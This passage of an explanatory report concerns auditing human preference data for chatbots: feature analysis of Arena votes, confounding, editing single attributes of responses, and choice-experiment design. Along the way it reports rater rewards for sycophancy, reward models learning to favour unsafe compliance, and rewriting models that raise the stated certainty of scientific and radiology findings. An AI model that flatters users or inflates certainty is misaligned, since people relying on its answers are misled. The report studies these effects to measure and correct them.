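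The method relies on embeddings, which represent correctness poorly, so the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Their results therefore can't show how much style compensates for an error. On the remaining questions, the features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

### The same attribute, opposite votes

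Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and compared general features across five of them. Several features raised a response's chances in one dataset and lowered them in another:

| Property of the response | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke | Reddit, Arena | Anthropic's public data |
| Informal tone | Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
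| Refusal of an unethical request | Anthropic's public data | Arena |

Developers often mix such datasets for training. A reward model trained on the mixture may learn a compromise that suits none of the groups, or it may learn which preference goes with which kinds of prompts.

The reason for a preference can also be easy to misread. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the center or left of politics. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize responses that emphasize sustainability when it is relevant.

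Community Alignment also links votes to individual annotators, many of whom judged enough conversations to estimate their individual tastes. Annotators disagreed most about whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. This is stronger evidence of lasting differences between people than Arena's votes, which mostly aren't linked to individual voters.

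### Refusals and the relabeling test

The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found on Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, had already studied refusals in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labeled responses. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, refusals for lack of ability or information won 16%, and normal responses won 36%. These figures are low because ties and "both bad" votes don't count as wins. Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content.

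These figures describe people who chose to make such requests. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, included that choice in a discrete choice model of Arena users, who decide whether to make a risky request as well as which model responds best, given that it may refuse. They found that proprietary models gave better responses but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Requiring the same moderation for all models could therefore strengthen the proprietary ones. The choice to make a request matters for an audit because a developer who changes what a model refuses may also change what people ask it.

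Movva and colleagues tested how votes against refusals affect a reward model. They took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which one response refused and the other typically complied with a harmful request, and reversed the votes so that the refusal won. They trained one reward model on the original data and others on the altered data. On the safety questions of a standard test, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Performance in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, did not measurably change.

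Since only the labels changed, the test shows that training on those votes made the reward model favor unsafe responses. It does not show why people voted that way. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may only correlate with what the raters cared about, but point out that a reward model can learn a feature either way. A developer can therefore use correlations to anticipate what training will reward. But to predict how users would react if only one feature changed, the developer needs to know that feature's causal effect.

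### Random models, but not random attributes

Arena randomizes which models a user sees, but not which responses contain tables. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that, in the same Arena releases, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30–40% of their responses, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. A vote for a response with a table is therefore often a vote for one of a few models, and it also reflects whatever else those models do well or badly.

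Suppose model X writes warmly in 80% of its responses and model Y in 20%. X is more capable and beats Y 70% of the time, whatever the tone. In 64% of their comparisons only X is warm, and in 4% only Y is. Across these two groups, the warm response wins 68% of the time, although warmth has no effect on anyone's vote. Adding a model effect removes the false association in this example, because X still wins 70% of the time when only Y is warm.

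HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, which sells access to human raters, shows how much this correction can matter. People in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and picked a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 23,707 people, with data through June 2026. Language models scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Prolific then estimated how each feature changes the odds of winning, with and without a control for each model's overall strength. An odds ratio of 1.33 means that one extra standard deviation of the feature raises the odds of winning by 33%.

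| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, model strength held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In log-odds, the weight on sycophancy falls from 0.29 to 0.11, so about 60% of the apparent reward comes from differences between models. The pooled ratio in Prolific's figures is too high, which suggests that the more sycophantic models tended to win for other reasons. Prolific instead attributes this part of the reward to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so that would make the pooled ratio too low.

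Noise in the sycophancy scores may also explain some of the drop. Averaging over hundreds of conversations measures a model's sycophancy fairly precisely. An analysis that holds the model fixed relies instead on differences between individual conversations, where scoring errors are proportionally larger. The ratio of 1.12 may therefore understate the reward for flattery, while 1.33 probably overstates it.

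### The 66% ceiling

Prolific also tried to predict each winner from the conversations, using length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores. Accuracy reached at most about 66%, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a language model to read both conversations and predict the winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model also saw the rater's past reasoning.

Another attempt lowered prediction accuracy by 1.4 points. A language model explained votes it had been shown, Prolific turned the explanations into features, and a model scored those features without seeing the votes. Prolific concluded that the explanations had been rationalizations. Movva and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it finds and describes its features before it uses any votes.

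The missing third could be noise or unmeasured preference. Having the same people judge the same conversations twice would help separate the two, but Prolific has not yet done this. Agreement rates at Anthropic and OpenAI offer a rough comparison. Under the formula used earlier for scale, those rates mean a perfect predictor could reach about 76% on Anthropic's data and 84% on OpenAI's. If HUMAINE's raters are equally consistent, the measured features miss something that matters to them.

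Asking raters about each quality separately did not help much. HUMAINE's participants also compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, but a single factor explains 65% of the variance in these four ratings and the overall verdict. People who like one model more tend to rate it higher on everything, so a rating of trust is partly a rating of general liking. Prolific suspects that the 65% is connected to the 66% ceiling, but the first is a share of variance and the second a share of correct predictions, so there is no general reason for them to match.

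### What the controls miss

A model effect controls only for qualities that stay constant across a model's responses. Differences between the models' averages account for 9% of the variance in Fradkin and colleagues' accuracy scores, and the other 91% is between responses from the same model. Qualities that nobody scored presumably also vary from response to response. Caoui fitted a similar mixed logit without an accuracy score for each response, and warns that the estimated weight on length probably includes the value of completeness and accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues' score partly addresses this problem, but their rubric excluded helpfulness, so a thorough answer and a merely wordy one can get the same score.

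Some attributes are missing from the records. Arena's public data don't include how long users waited for a response. Caoui found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were less popular than their benchmark scores would predict, and suggests that users disliked the wait. Fradkin and colleagues analyzed the same data releases using accuracy scores and a different set of models, and found no clear penalty for reasoning models. Without response times, neither analysis can isolate the effect of speed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for loading time, length and formatting.

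Adding features that overlap makes it harder to estimate the effect of each. Fradkin and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.84 between two measures of reading difficulty. They kept only one because few pairs would let them separate the two effects. The weight on that measure therefore partly reflects the other.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests using tools from causal inference for problems like these. One is sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. For example, if completeness has a correlation of 0.5 with length, then in a linear approximation it would need a weight of 0.78 per standard deviation to account for the whole weight of 0.39 on length. That is about as much as a response loses when its accuracy score falls from perfect to 4. An auditor who finds a weight that large implausible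 can conclude that users reward length partly for its own sake.

Another tool is partial identification, which gives a range instead of a single estimate. If the weight on completeness is between 0 and 0.4, the weight on length is between 0.19 and 0.39. The range depends on assumptions that researchers can't check using the votes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) therefore argues for changing data collection so that researchers deliberately vary the hidden factors instead of relying on whatever users ask and models answer.

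### Who votes, and when

According to Caoui, Arena attracts researchers, engineers and early adopters, and mathematics and coding made up 21% of its English prompts. Among ChatGPT users, that share fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025. An auditor can give technical prompts less weight to match ordinary use, but the Arena users who asked the other questions, such as engineers asking for recipes, may still not be typical of everyone who asks them.

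Voluntary voting causes a further problem if the decision to vote depends on the responses. Suppose half of users like tables and pick the response with one 70% of the time, while the other half dislike tables and pick it 30% of the time. If everyone voted, tables would win half of these comparisons. But if the people who like tables are twice as likely to vote when they see one, tables win 57%. Fradkin and colleagues have to assume that the mix of tastes among voters is the same whatever responses they saw. To check this, an auditor would need to know which comparisons people read but didn't vote on.

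## How can one attribute of a response be changed without changing the rest?

In logged votes, long responses tend to be more accurate, and tables tend to come from a few models. An experiment can remove these correlations, but only if the auditor can produce two responses that differ in one attribute and match in everything else that raters care about.

Changing one attribute of a chatbot's response is harder than changing one attribute of a product description, because the same words determine the response's tone, length and factual content. A card describing a medicine lists its side effects and dosing schedule on separate lines, so a researcher can change one line and leave the others alone.

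Length is the clearest example of an attribute that is hard to change alone, because adding words usually adds content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate features such as length and jargon, then asked people to compare the versions. In their example of a length edit, a ten-word sentence about how exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress grows to 41 words. The longer version also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training and cortisol, and calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". Raters may therefore prefer it for the advice or reject it for the jargon, rather than for its length.

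The auditor first has to decide what "longer" means, because using more words for the same facts and adding new facts are different attributes. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule that assigns texts to levels a codebook function. They argue that no single rule is correct, but that a good one has label fidelity, meaning that the text would not surprise a reader who had seen only the label. "Longer" is a poor label for the exercise edit by this standard.

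### Four ways to build the versions

| Method | What it holds fixed | What may change as well |
|---|---|---|
| Template with slots | Every word outside the slot | Very little, but few attributes fit in a slot |
| Hand editing | Most of the content and wording | Length, emphasis, strength of the claims |
| Instructions to the generating model | The prompt and the model | Facts, examples, order, length |
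| Rewriting by a language model | Most of the content | Spelling, fluency, expressed certainty, length |

The auditor can use a template, writing the response once and leaving a gap for the part that varies. Caprini and co-authors built answers from templates. The method works for numbers, names and dates, but not for tone, which depends on wording throughout the response.

Hand editing works better for changing tone. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, studied how intellectual humility, such as admitting doubt and respecting the other side, affects reactions to political arguments. One group of participants wrote 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, about half of them humble. The researchers then trained a second group to reverse the humility of each argument without changing anything else. These editors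 could copy and paste the original, which kept even its typos. A third group of 1,400 people rated the results. On a five-point scale, humility made arguments seem 0.57 points less aggressive, but also 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive.

One published edit made an argument for gun control humbler, but it also changed the demand from "immediately" to "soon" and lengthened the text from 25 words to 38. Tierney and colleagues present the pair as a success because both versions keep the colorful phrase "weapons of murder". But a weaker demand might be less persuasive even without the humility.

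They also tested leaving the texts unedited and using a language model to adjust for the other differences between them. In simulations based on their own texts, with strong confounding added, two such methods missed the true effect, while one simple method based on word counts recovered it. A language model that represents a text well also represents its humility, so adjusting for that representation adjusts for humility too, which leaves no arrogant texts comparable to the humble ones.

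The third method is to ask a model for a new response for each level of the attribute, as Hosking and co-authors did to vary how assertive answers were. This is quick and the results read naturally, but separate drafts can also differ in their facts and examples. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) propose using the generating model's internal representation of each text to separate the attribute from everything else. Tierney and colleagues object to an earlier version of this proposal because it relies on an untestable assumption about that representation.

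Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, kept their drafts closer together by making each from an earlier one. They wanted six versions of every answer, crossing two amounts of detail with three levels of confidence, and defined the levels by features that a person can count:

| Attribute | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Low | One citation, one key fact, at most one statistic |
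| Detail | High | At least two of each |
| Confidence | Low | Hedging, such as "might" or "possibly" |
| Confidence | Medium | Neither hedging nor strong assertion |
| Confidence | High | Strong assertion, such as "undoubtedly" |

A language model first wrote the low-detail answer with medium confidence. The researchers gave that answer back to the model along with extra facts to get a high-detail version, then gave it both versions along with hedging or assertive phrases to get the other four. In the fact-checking task, all six were correct, so the more confident answers were not also more accurate. But "detail" still combines citations, facts and statistics, and presumably length, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

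Rewriting by a language model is the easiest method to use on a large scale. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, had Llama 3 405B rewrite Reddit comments to vary 19 attributes, from formality and humor to values such as tradition. They state three aims for every rewrite:

- its meaning is approximately that of the original;
- the target attribute is approximately at the requested level;
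- every other attribute is approximately where it was.

These are good aims for any edit, but some pairs of attributes make them hard to meet. A comment can hardly become much more empathetic without also becoming more supportive, and both attributes are on the list. Li and colleagues used the rewrites to train small models to detect each attribute, and treated the requested level as the true one. An auditor who did the same would be assuming that the rewriter had followed its instructions exactly.

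### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one attribute of a response may change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. Their method removes the effect of these unintended changes by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. One review started with a vowel and was full of typos, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that the reward model takes off two points for an opening vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing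 the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

The same approach works for votes. Suppose a warm tone adds 0.3 to a response's utility, and the rewriter's polish adds 0.5 in total, no matter how many times it rewrites the text. The table shows the utilities when the original is neutral and when it is warm.

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of warmth from one rewrite | Effect of warmth from two rewrites |
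|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: 0 | Warm: 0.8 | Neutral: 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Warm: 0.3 | Neutral: 0.5 | Warm: 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

If raters compared the original with the first rewrite, the warm version would win 69% of votes in the first row and 45% in the second. If they compared the two rewrites, the warm version would win 57% in both rows.

Averaging the two single-rewrite estimates also gives 0.3. Tierney and colleagues' design benefits from this because their editors worked in both directions, so any clumsiness from editing affected the humble and arrogant versions about equally. But the average is right only if the habit affects both kinds of original equally. In Reber and colleagues' test it did not, because they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two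 rewrites stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues proved that their method is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter adds 20 words whenever it makes a response warmer and removes them whenever it makes one neutral, the two rewrites still differ in length. Likewise, double rewriting can't remove the extra exercise advice from Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, because the advice is only in the long version.

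The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score at every level of the attribute. This would fail if polish raised the score of a warm response more than that of a neutral one. Both texts in the comparison have also been through the rewriter, so the estimate describes polished responses, which may not be typical of the dataset.

Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60. In tests of real reward models, the apparent preference for length was much smaller between rewrites than between naturally long and short responses.

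### When a style edit changes honesty

A rewriter can also change how certain a text is, which does more harm than changing its typos. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models preserve certainty when they rephrase a text. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

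The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the radiology findings in plain language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which of two texts expressed more certainty. It was not told which was the original. It judged every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different text in each order, the pair counted as a tie. The table shows the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed.

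| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama lowered it more often in radiology. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 56% of findings when it rewrote them as news, compared with 75% for Haiku, and GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

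These percentages include slight shifts, and judgments of certainty are partly subjective. The 129 people who judged 240 of the pairs often disagreed. The judge model's correlation with the average human verdict was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the model was at least as reliable as one more person.

An edit meant to change a response's tone can also change its honesty. Suppose a rewriter makes responses warmer and, in a fifth of them, deletes an admission of doubt. If raters give confident wording a weight of 0.5, the auditor's estimate of the weight on warmth will be about 0.1 too high, because it will include some of the raters' preference for overconfident responses.

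Telling the rewriter to be careful helps only partly. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 51% to 40% across the five models. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which would reduce the bias in an average weight, but many individual pairs would still differ in certainty.

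Whether rewriting twice would help depends on the text. When models repeatedly paraphrased scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, so two successive rewrites should be similarly confident. In radiology, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. The second rewrite of such text may be more confident than the first, and comparing the two would not remove that difference.

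### Conditions for a causal reading

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, set out four conditions under which the average difference in responses to texts with and without an attribute is the effect of that attribute:

1. A person's response depends only on the text that person reads, not on what others read.
2. The researcher assigns texts to people at random.
3. The attribute and some set of unmeasured features together account for how people respond on average, and every combination of those features occurs both with and without the attribute.
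4. The unmeasured features are either unrelated to the attribute across the texts or have no effect on the response.

An experiment can be designed to meet the first two conditions. The fourth is the hardest to meet because randomizing who reads which text, like Arena's random choice of models, doesn't separate the attribute from the features that come with it. Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing, and judged that 66% of 29 survey experiments in two leading political science journals were vulnerable to it.

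Almost all of those experiments (97%) also used a single text for each condition. Even a perfect edit of one text shows only the attribute's effect in that text, so Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions. They tested whether a reminder of America's legal commitments to Hong Kong increased support for protesters there. They wrote the reminder in 100 ways and assembled short texts from several kinds of statement, which gave 555,660 possible texts. The reminder raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale among 1,983 people, and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment with 2,072.

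Many of the reminders mentioned dates around 1990, which may have made the commitment seem long-standing. Because some versions had dates and others didn't, Fong and Grimmer could measure this feature afterwards and adjust for it. The effects became 4.7 and 2.5 points. With one text per condition, they would have had to run a new experiment.

They advise against adjusting for features caused by the attribute. A warm response may contain more exclamation marks than a neutral one, but holding their number fixed would remove some of the warmth. The softer "soon" in the gun control argument could be a leak or part of being humble, depending on how the researcher defines humility. This is a reason to write the definition down before editing starts.

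### Inserting one factual error

A template works well for the error in the election example. The auditor writes "A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win" and replaces 270 with 250 in the wrong version. The two versions then have the same length, tone and formatting.

The rest of the response has to be consistent with both numbers. If it also mentions that there are 538 electors and that the winner needs a majority, the wrong version contradicts itself, and a rater can find the error by arithmetic. The auditor would then be measuring a penalty for inconsistency as well as for the error. The simplest solution is to leave the total out of both versions. A sentence about a 269–269 tie would also reveal the error, so the long response should not include one.

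The auditor should insert the wrong number, 250, after a language model has written the warm and neutral versions. Otherwise the model may correct it, just as GPT-4o corrected typos. For length, the auditor can write two long versions, one that only elaborates on the facts in the short version and one that adds new facts, and treat them as separate levels.

One error about one election is not enough to estimate the weight on correctness in general. The auditor needs many prompts, with errors in dates, names, causes and numbers, some easier to notice than others. If early votes lead the auditor to change what counts as an error, the auditor should make the final estimate from votes that were not used to decide on that change, as Egami and colleagues recommend.

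People who won't vote in the experiment should then check the texts. One group can read single versions without knowing what the auditor changed, list every factual claim and check each one against a reference. The lists for the two versions should differ only in the number of votes needed to win. Another group can rate each version's warmth, confidence and clarity. A small group could easily miss a real difference, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and collect enough ratings to detect a larger one.

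Tierney and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their edits. After their evaluators had given their reactions, they learned what intellectual humility was and rated a different set of texts for it from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped the 6% of texts in which the edit had moved humility in the wrong direction. But the check covered only the attribute the researchers meant to change, so it could not have detected the change from "immediately" to "soon".

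A check should establish what a text contains, whether or not every rater notices it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants misread which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials. If an auditor removed the raters who missed the incorrect 250, the estimated weight on correctness would be too high, because a developer's real raters also miss errors.

Even accurate edits can produce odd combinations. One of Wu and colleagues' low-confidence answers says that the 2016 Olympics "might" have been in Rio de Janeiro, and cites *Encyclopedia Britannica*. A rater may find it strange that a chatbot doubts a simple fact while citing an encyclopedia for it, and vote against the answer for that reason. Removing such combinations would leave doubt and citations correlated again. The election example avoids the strangeness by expressing doubt about a detail that a careful writer might be unsure of.

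## Which comparisons should raters see, and how many?

The election example has 32 profiles and 496 possible pairs for a single prompt. An auditor with hundreds of prompts can't realistically write and check every version, and no rater would judge every pair. The auditor has to choose which profiles to write, which to show side by side, and how many votes to collect. These choices determine which attribute weights the auditor can estimate, and how precisely.

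### Leaving out profiles

Each of the five attributes is coded +1 if the response is correct, admits doubt, is warm, is long or uses lists, respectively, and −1 for the opposite. The auditor could keep only the 16 profiles whose five codes multiply to +1. In this half fraction, each level still appears in eight profiles, and no two attributes are correlated.

The drawback of using only 16 profiles is aliasing, which means that auditors can't separate certain effects using the votes. In these profiles, the code for lists always equals the product of the other four codes. If raters reacted in some special way to the combination of correctness, doubt, warmth and length, it would look like a preference for lists. Few auditors would worry about that, because effects that depend on four attributes at once are usually small.

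Smaller fractions are riskier. Suppose the auditor writes only eight profiles, one for each combination of correctness, doubt and length. The auditor then sets tone by multiplying the codes for correctness and doubt, and lists by multiplying the codes for correctness and length. Lists then appear only in responses that are either correct and long or wrong and short. If raters reward length more when the answer is correct, the estimated weight on lists will be too high, and collecting more votes won't fix it.

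### Pairing the profiles

This kind of effect, where the reward for one attribute depends on another, is called an interaction. Its code is the product of the two attributes' codes. A correct, long response has a product of (+1)(+1) = +1, and a wrong, short one has (−1)(−1) = +1. Only differences between responses affect a vote in the logit model, and these two responses have the same interaction code. So do a correct, short response and a wrong, long one, since both products are −1. A pair that differs on both attributes therefore gives no information about their interaction. To learn whether raters forgive errors in long responses, the auditor needs pairs that match on one attribute and differ on the other, such as a long and a short response that are both wrong.

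One design pairs each profile in the half fraction with its opposite, which differs in all five attributes. The opposites are the 16 profiles that the half fraction left out, so the design uses every profile but only 16 of the 496 possible pairs. When votes are close, these pairs give as much information about the five separate weights as any pairs can. But they give none about two-way interactions, and raters have to weigh five differences at once. An auditor who writes only the half fraction can form 120 pairs from it, 80 that differ in two attributes and 40 that differ in four.

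### Information and D-error

The precision of the estimates depends on the information matrix. For the binary logit, it is

M = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over all the votes. For each vote, p is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first response, and d is the list of attribute differences between the two responses. With only one attribute, M is the sum of p(1 − p)d². The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and close to zero when nearly everyone would pick the same one. The inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so the square roots of its diagonal entries approximate their standard errors.

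To compare designs, researchers usually reduce the matrix to one number. The D-error, as Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018) define it in *D-efficient or deficient?*, is

D-error = det(M⁻¹)^(1/K)

where K is the number of weights and M covers one respondent answering every question in the design. Halving the D-error is worth as much as doubling the number of votes.

Suppose an audit has 400 pairs. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is wrong, and one is long and the other is short. Weights are again the change in log-odds from one level to the other, so every difference is +1 or −1. If votes are nearly even, each diagonal entry of M is about 400 × 0.25 = 100. The table compares a design in which the correct response is longer in half of the pairs with one in which it is longer in nearly all of them.

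| | Correct response is longer in 50% of pairs | Correct response is longer in 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the differences | 0 | 0.8 |
| Variance of each weight | 1/100 | 1/(100 × (1 − 0.8²)) = 1/36 |
| Standard error of each weight | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| D-error, all 400 votes | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.10 | 400 | 1,111 |

The second design needs 2.8 times as many pairs because only 40 of its 400 pairs trade off correctness against length. Logged votes often contain too few such pairs.

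### How many votes

An estimate has an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the true weight is 2.8 times the estimate's standard error. To detect a weight of 0.1, which raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, the auditor needs a standard error of 0.036. That takes about 3,100 independent pairs in the balanced design, but about 8,700 if 90% of the correct responses are also the longer ones.

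A weight of 0.1 is small but not unusually so. It corresponds to an AMCE of about 2.5 percentage points when votes are close and every attribute is random. Molitor and colleagues cite a review of published conjoint experiments. In that review, the middle half of effects ran from about 2 to 12 points, and the middle half of studies collected 3,000 to 11,000 choices.

Votes are rarely independent, though, because each rater judges several pairs and several raters judge each prompt. If the weight itself varies between raters and between prompts, the variance of its average is roughly

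4/(votes) + (SD between raters)²/(raters) + (SD between prompts)²/(prompts)

If tastes follow a normal distribution, the Arena estimates by Fradkin and colleagues imply a standard deviation between users of roughly 0.3 for length and 0.8 for tables, and raters might vary by similar amounts. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 between raters and 0.3 between prompts, and 314 raters cast ten votes each across 50 prompts. This variation raises the standard error from 0.036 to 0.062 and lowers the chance of detecting a weight of 0.1 from 80% to 36%.

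Hiring more raters would not be enough, because the variation between 50 prompts alone adds 0.3²/50 = 0.0018 to the variance, and the auditor can allow only 0.0013 in total. With 200 prompts, about 790 raters casting ten votes each would restore the 80% chance.

### Designing around a guess

The information in a vote depends on p, and p depends on the weights the auditor is trying to estimate. So the designer has to start from a guess, called a prior. The simplest prior sets every weight to zero, which makes both responses equally likely to win each vote.

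A better guess can make the votes more informative. With the earlier weights of 1.2 for correctness and 0.4 per standard deviation of length, a correct response would split the vote evenly with a wrong one that was three standard deviations longer. If the correct response were three standard deviations longer instead, it would win 92% of the time, and each vote would provide less than a third as much information.

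Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, proposed using priors to find pairs with similar utilities. Balance can't be the only aim, because if every pair set an error against three standard deviations of length, we would learn only that raters consider this an even trade. Weights of 1.2 for an error and 0.4 per standard deviation of length would fit the votes no better than 2.4 and 0.8, so the D-error would be infinite. Their method weighs utility balance against three other goals: uncorrelated attributes, equal use of every level, and few pairs that share a level. Across five designs, it reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The reductions were smaller but still substantial when the priors were badly wrong.

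These calculations assume that raters are equally consistent on every pair, but evenly matched pairs are the hardest to judge. If the difficulty shrinks all the weights by a fifth relative to the noise, each vote carries 0.8² = 64% as much information, which cancels a 36% reduction in the number of respondents needed.

A Bayesian design allows for doubt about the prior by averaging the D-error, or a similar measure, over a range of plausible weights. Sándor and Wedel (2001), in *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs*, asked managers for their best guesses and how sure they were. The resulting design produced standard errors 30–50% lower than those from the usual procedures, equivalent to having two to four times as many respondents. An auditor could question the people who run a developer's annotation projects in the same way, or start from weights estimated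 from logged votes.

### When the guess is wrong

Walker and colleagues tested how wrong a prior can be before it does harm. They simulated travelers choosing between two options that differed in time and cost, using ten designs of 200 choices each. Most of the designs that needed a prior assumed that travelers valued an hour at $20. They then varied the true value from $0 to $100 an hour.

The design with the lowest D-error at $20 did best when the true value was between $10 and $30. It did worst when the value was below $5 or above $40, and its estimates deteriorated badly above $50. A Bayesian design with a wide prior held up until about $80, no further than randomly chosen pairs did.

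Running a pilot first did not solve the problem. Walker and colleagues simulated studies with 1,000 responses, using the first 50 or 200 to estimate priors for the rest. This did worse than using all 1,000 in a single design with no prior when the true value was moderate, but better when it was extreme. The advantage of random selection was less clear in a more realistic design about when people leave for work.

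An orthogonal design, in which attributes are uncorrelated, performed best overall after the researchers removed choices where one option was both faster and cheaper. Nearly everyone picks that option, so these choices reveal little about how people trade time against money. An auditor can't use formatting to remove pairs in this way because raters disagree about whether lists improve a response. It is safer to assume that raters prefer correct responses, but the auditor should still keep some pairs that differ only in one error, because they test most directly whether raters catch it.

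The gain from an efficient design can be small even with sensible priors. *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* reports that efficient designs had D-errors only about 5–6% lower than an orthogonal design in a field comparison. In *Mode substitution induced by electric mobility hubs*, Liao, Vleugel and colleagues (2023) had no good estimates for services that were still new, so they chose an orthogonal design for a survey in Amsterdam, citing Walker and colleagues' results.

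### Randomizing everything

Political scientists usually draw both profiles at random. This requires no prior and lets the auditor estimate AMCEs. It also produces pairs that match on some attributes, which the auditor needs to estimate interactions.

Randomization requires more pairs, however, when attributes have only two levels. Walker and colleagues' times and costs had eight levels each, so two random options had the same travel time in only one choice out of eight. Length has two levels in the election responses, so two random responses have the same length half the time, and those pairs provide no direct information about the weight on length. Detecting a weight of 0.1 with random pairs would take about 6,300 pairs, twice as many as when every pair differs in every attribute.

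The auditor can compromise by making exactly three of the five attributes, chosen at random, differ in each pair. Each attribute then differs in 60% of pairs, and the requirement falls to about 5,200. But the levels of one response now depend on those of the other, so comparing averages no longer gives the standard AMCE, and the auditor needs a choice model.

### Holding some attributes constant

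Partial profile designs hold some attributes constant within each pair, mainly to make choices easier. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) cites evidence that they can reduce dropout by 30% and increase the consistency of choices by 33%. If greater consistency means that all weights grow by a third relative to the noise, each vote becomes 1.33² ≈ 1.8 times as informative. That would slightly more than make up for each attribute differing in only 60% of pairs.

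Which attributes to hold constant depends on the interactions the auditor expects, and these are hard to know in advance. Mao and Kessels built three designs for a hypothetical study with six attributes and 24 pairs, each with one attribute held constant. They optimized one for a model without interactions, one for a model in which the first attribute interacts with two others, and one for both models at once. The interaction design held the first attribute constant in 15 of the 24 pairs. They then compared each design with the best one they could find for the true model, in ten simulated scenarios:

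| Design | No interactions | Both interactions, at their strongest | Average of ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without interactions | 100% | 74% | 84% |
| With interactions | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Both models at once | 98% | 94% | 96% |

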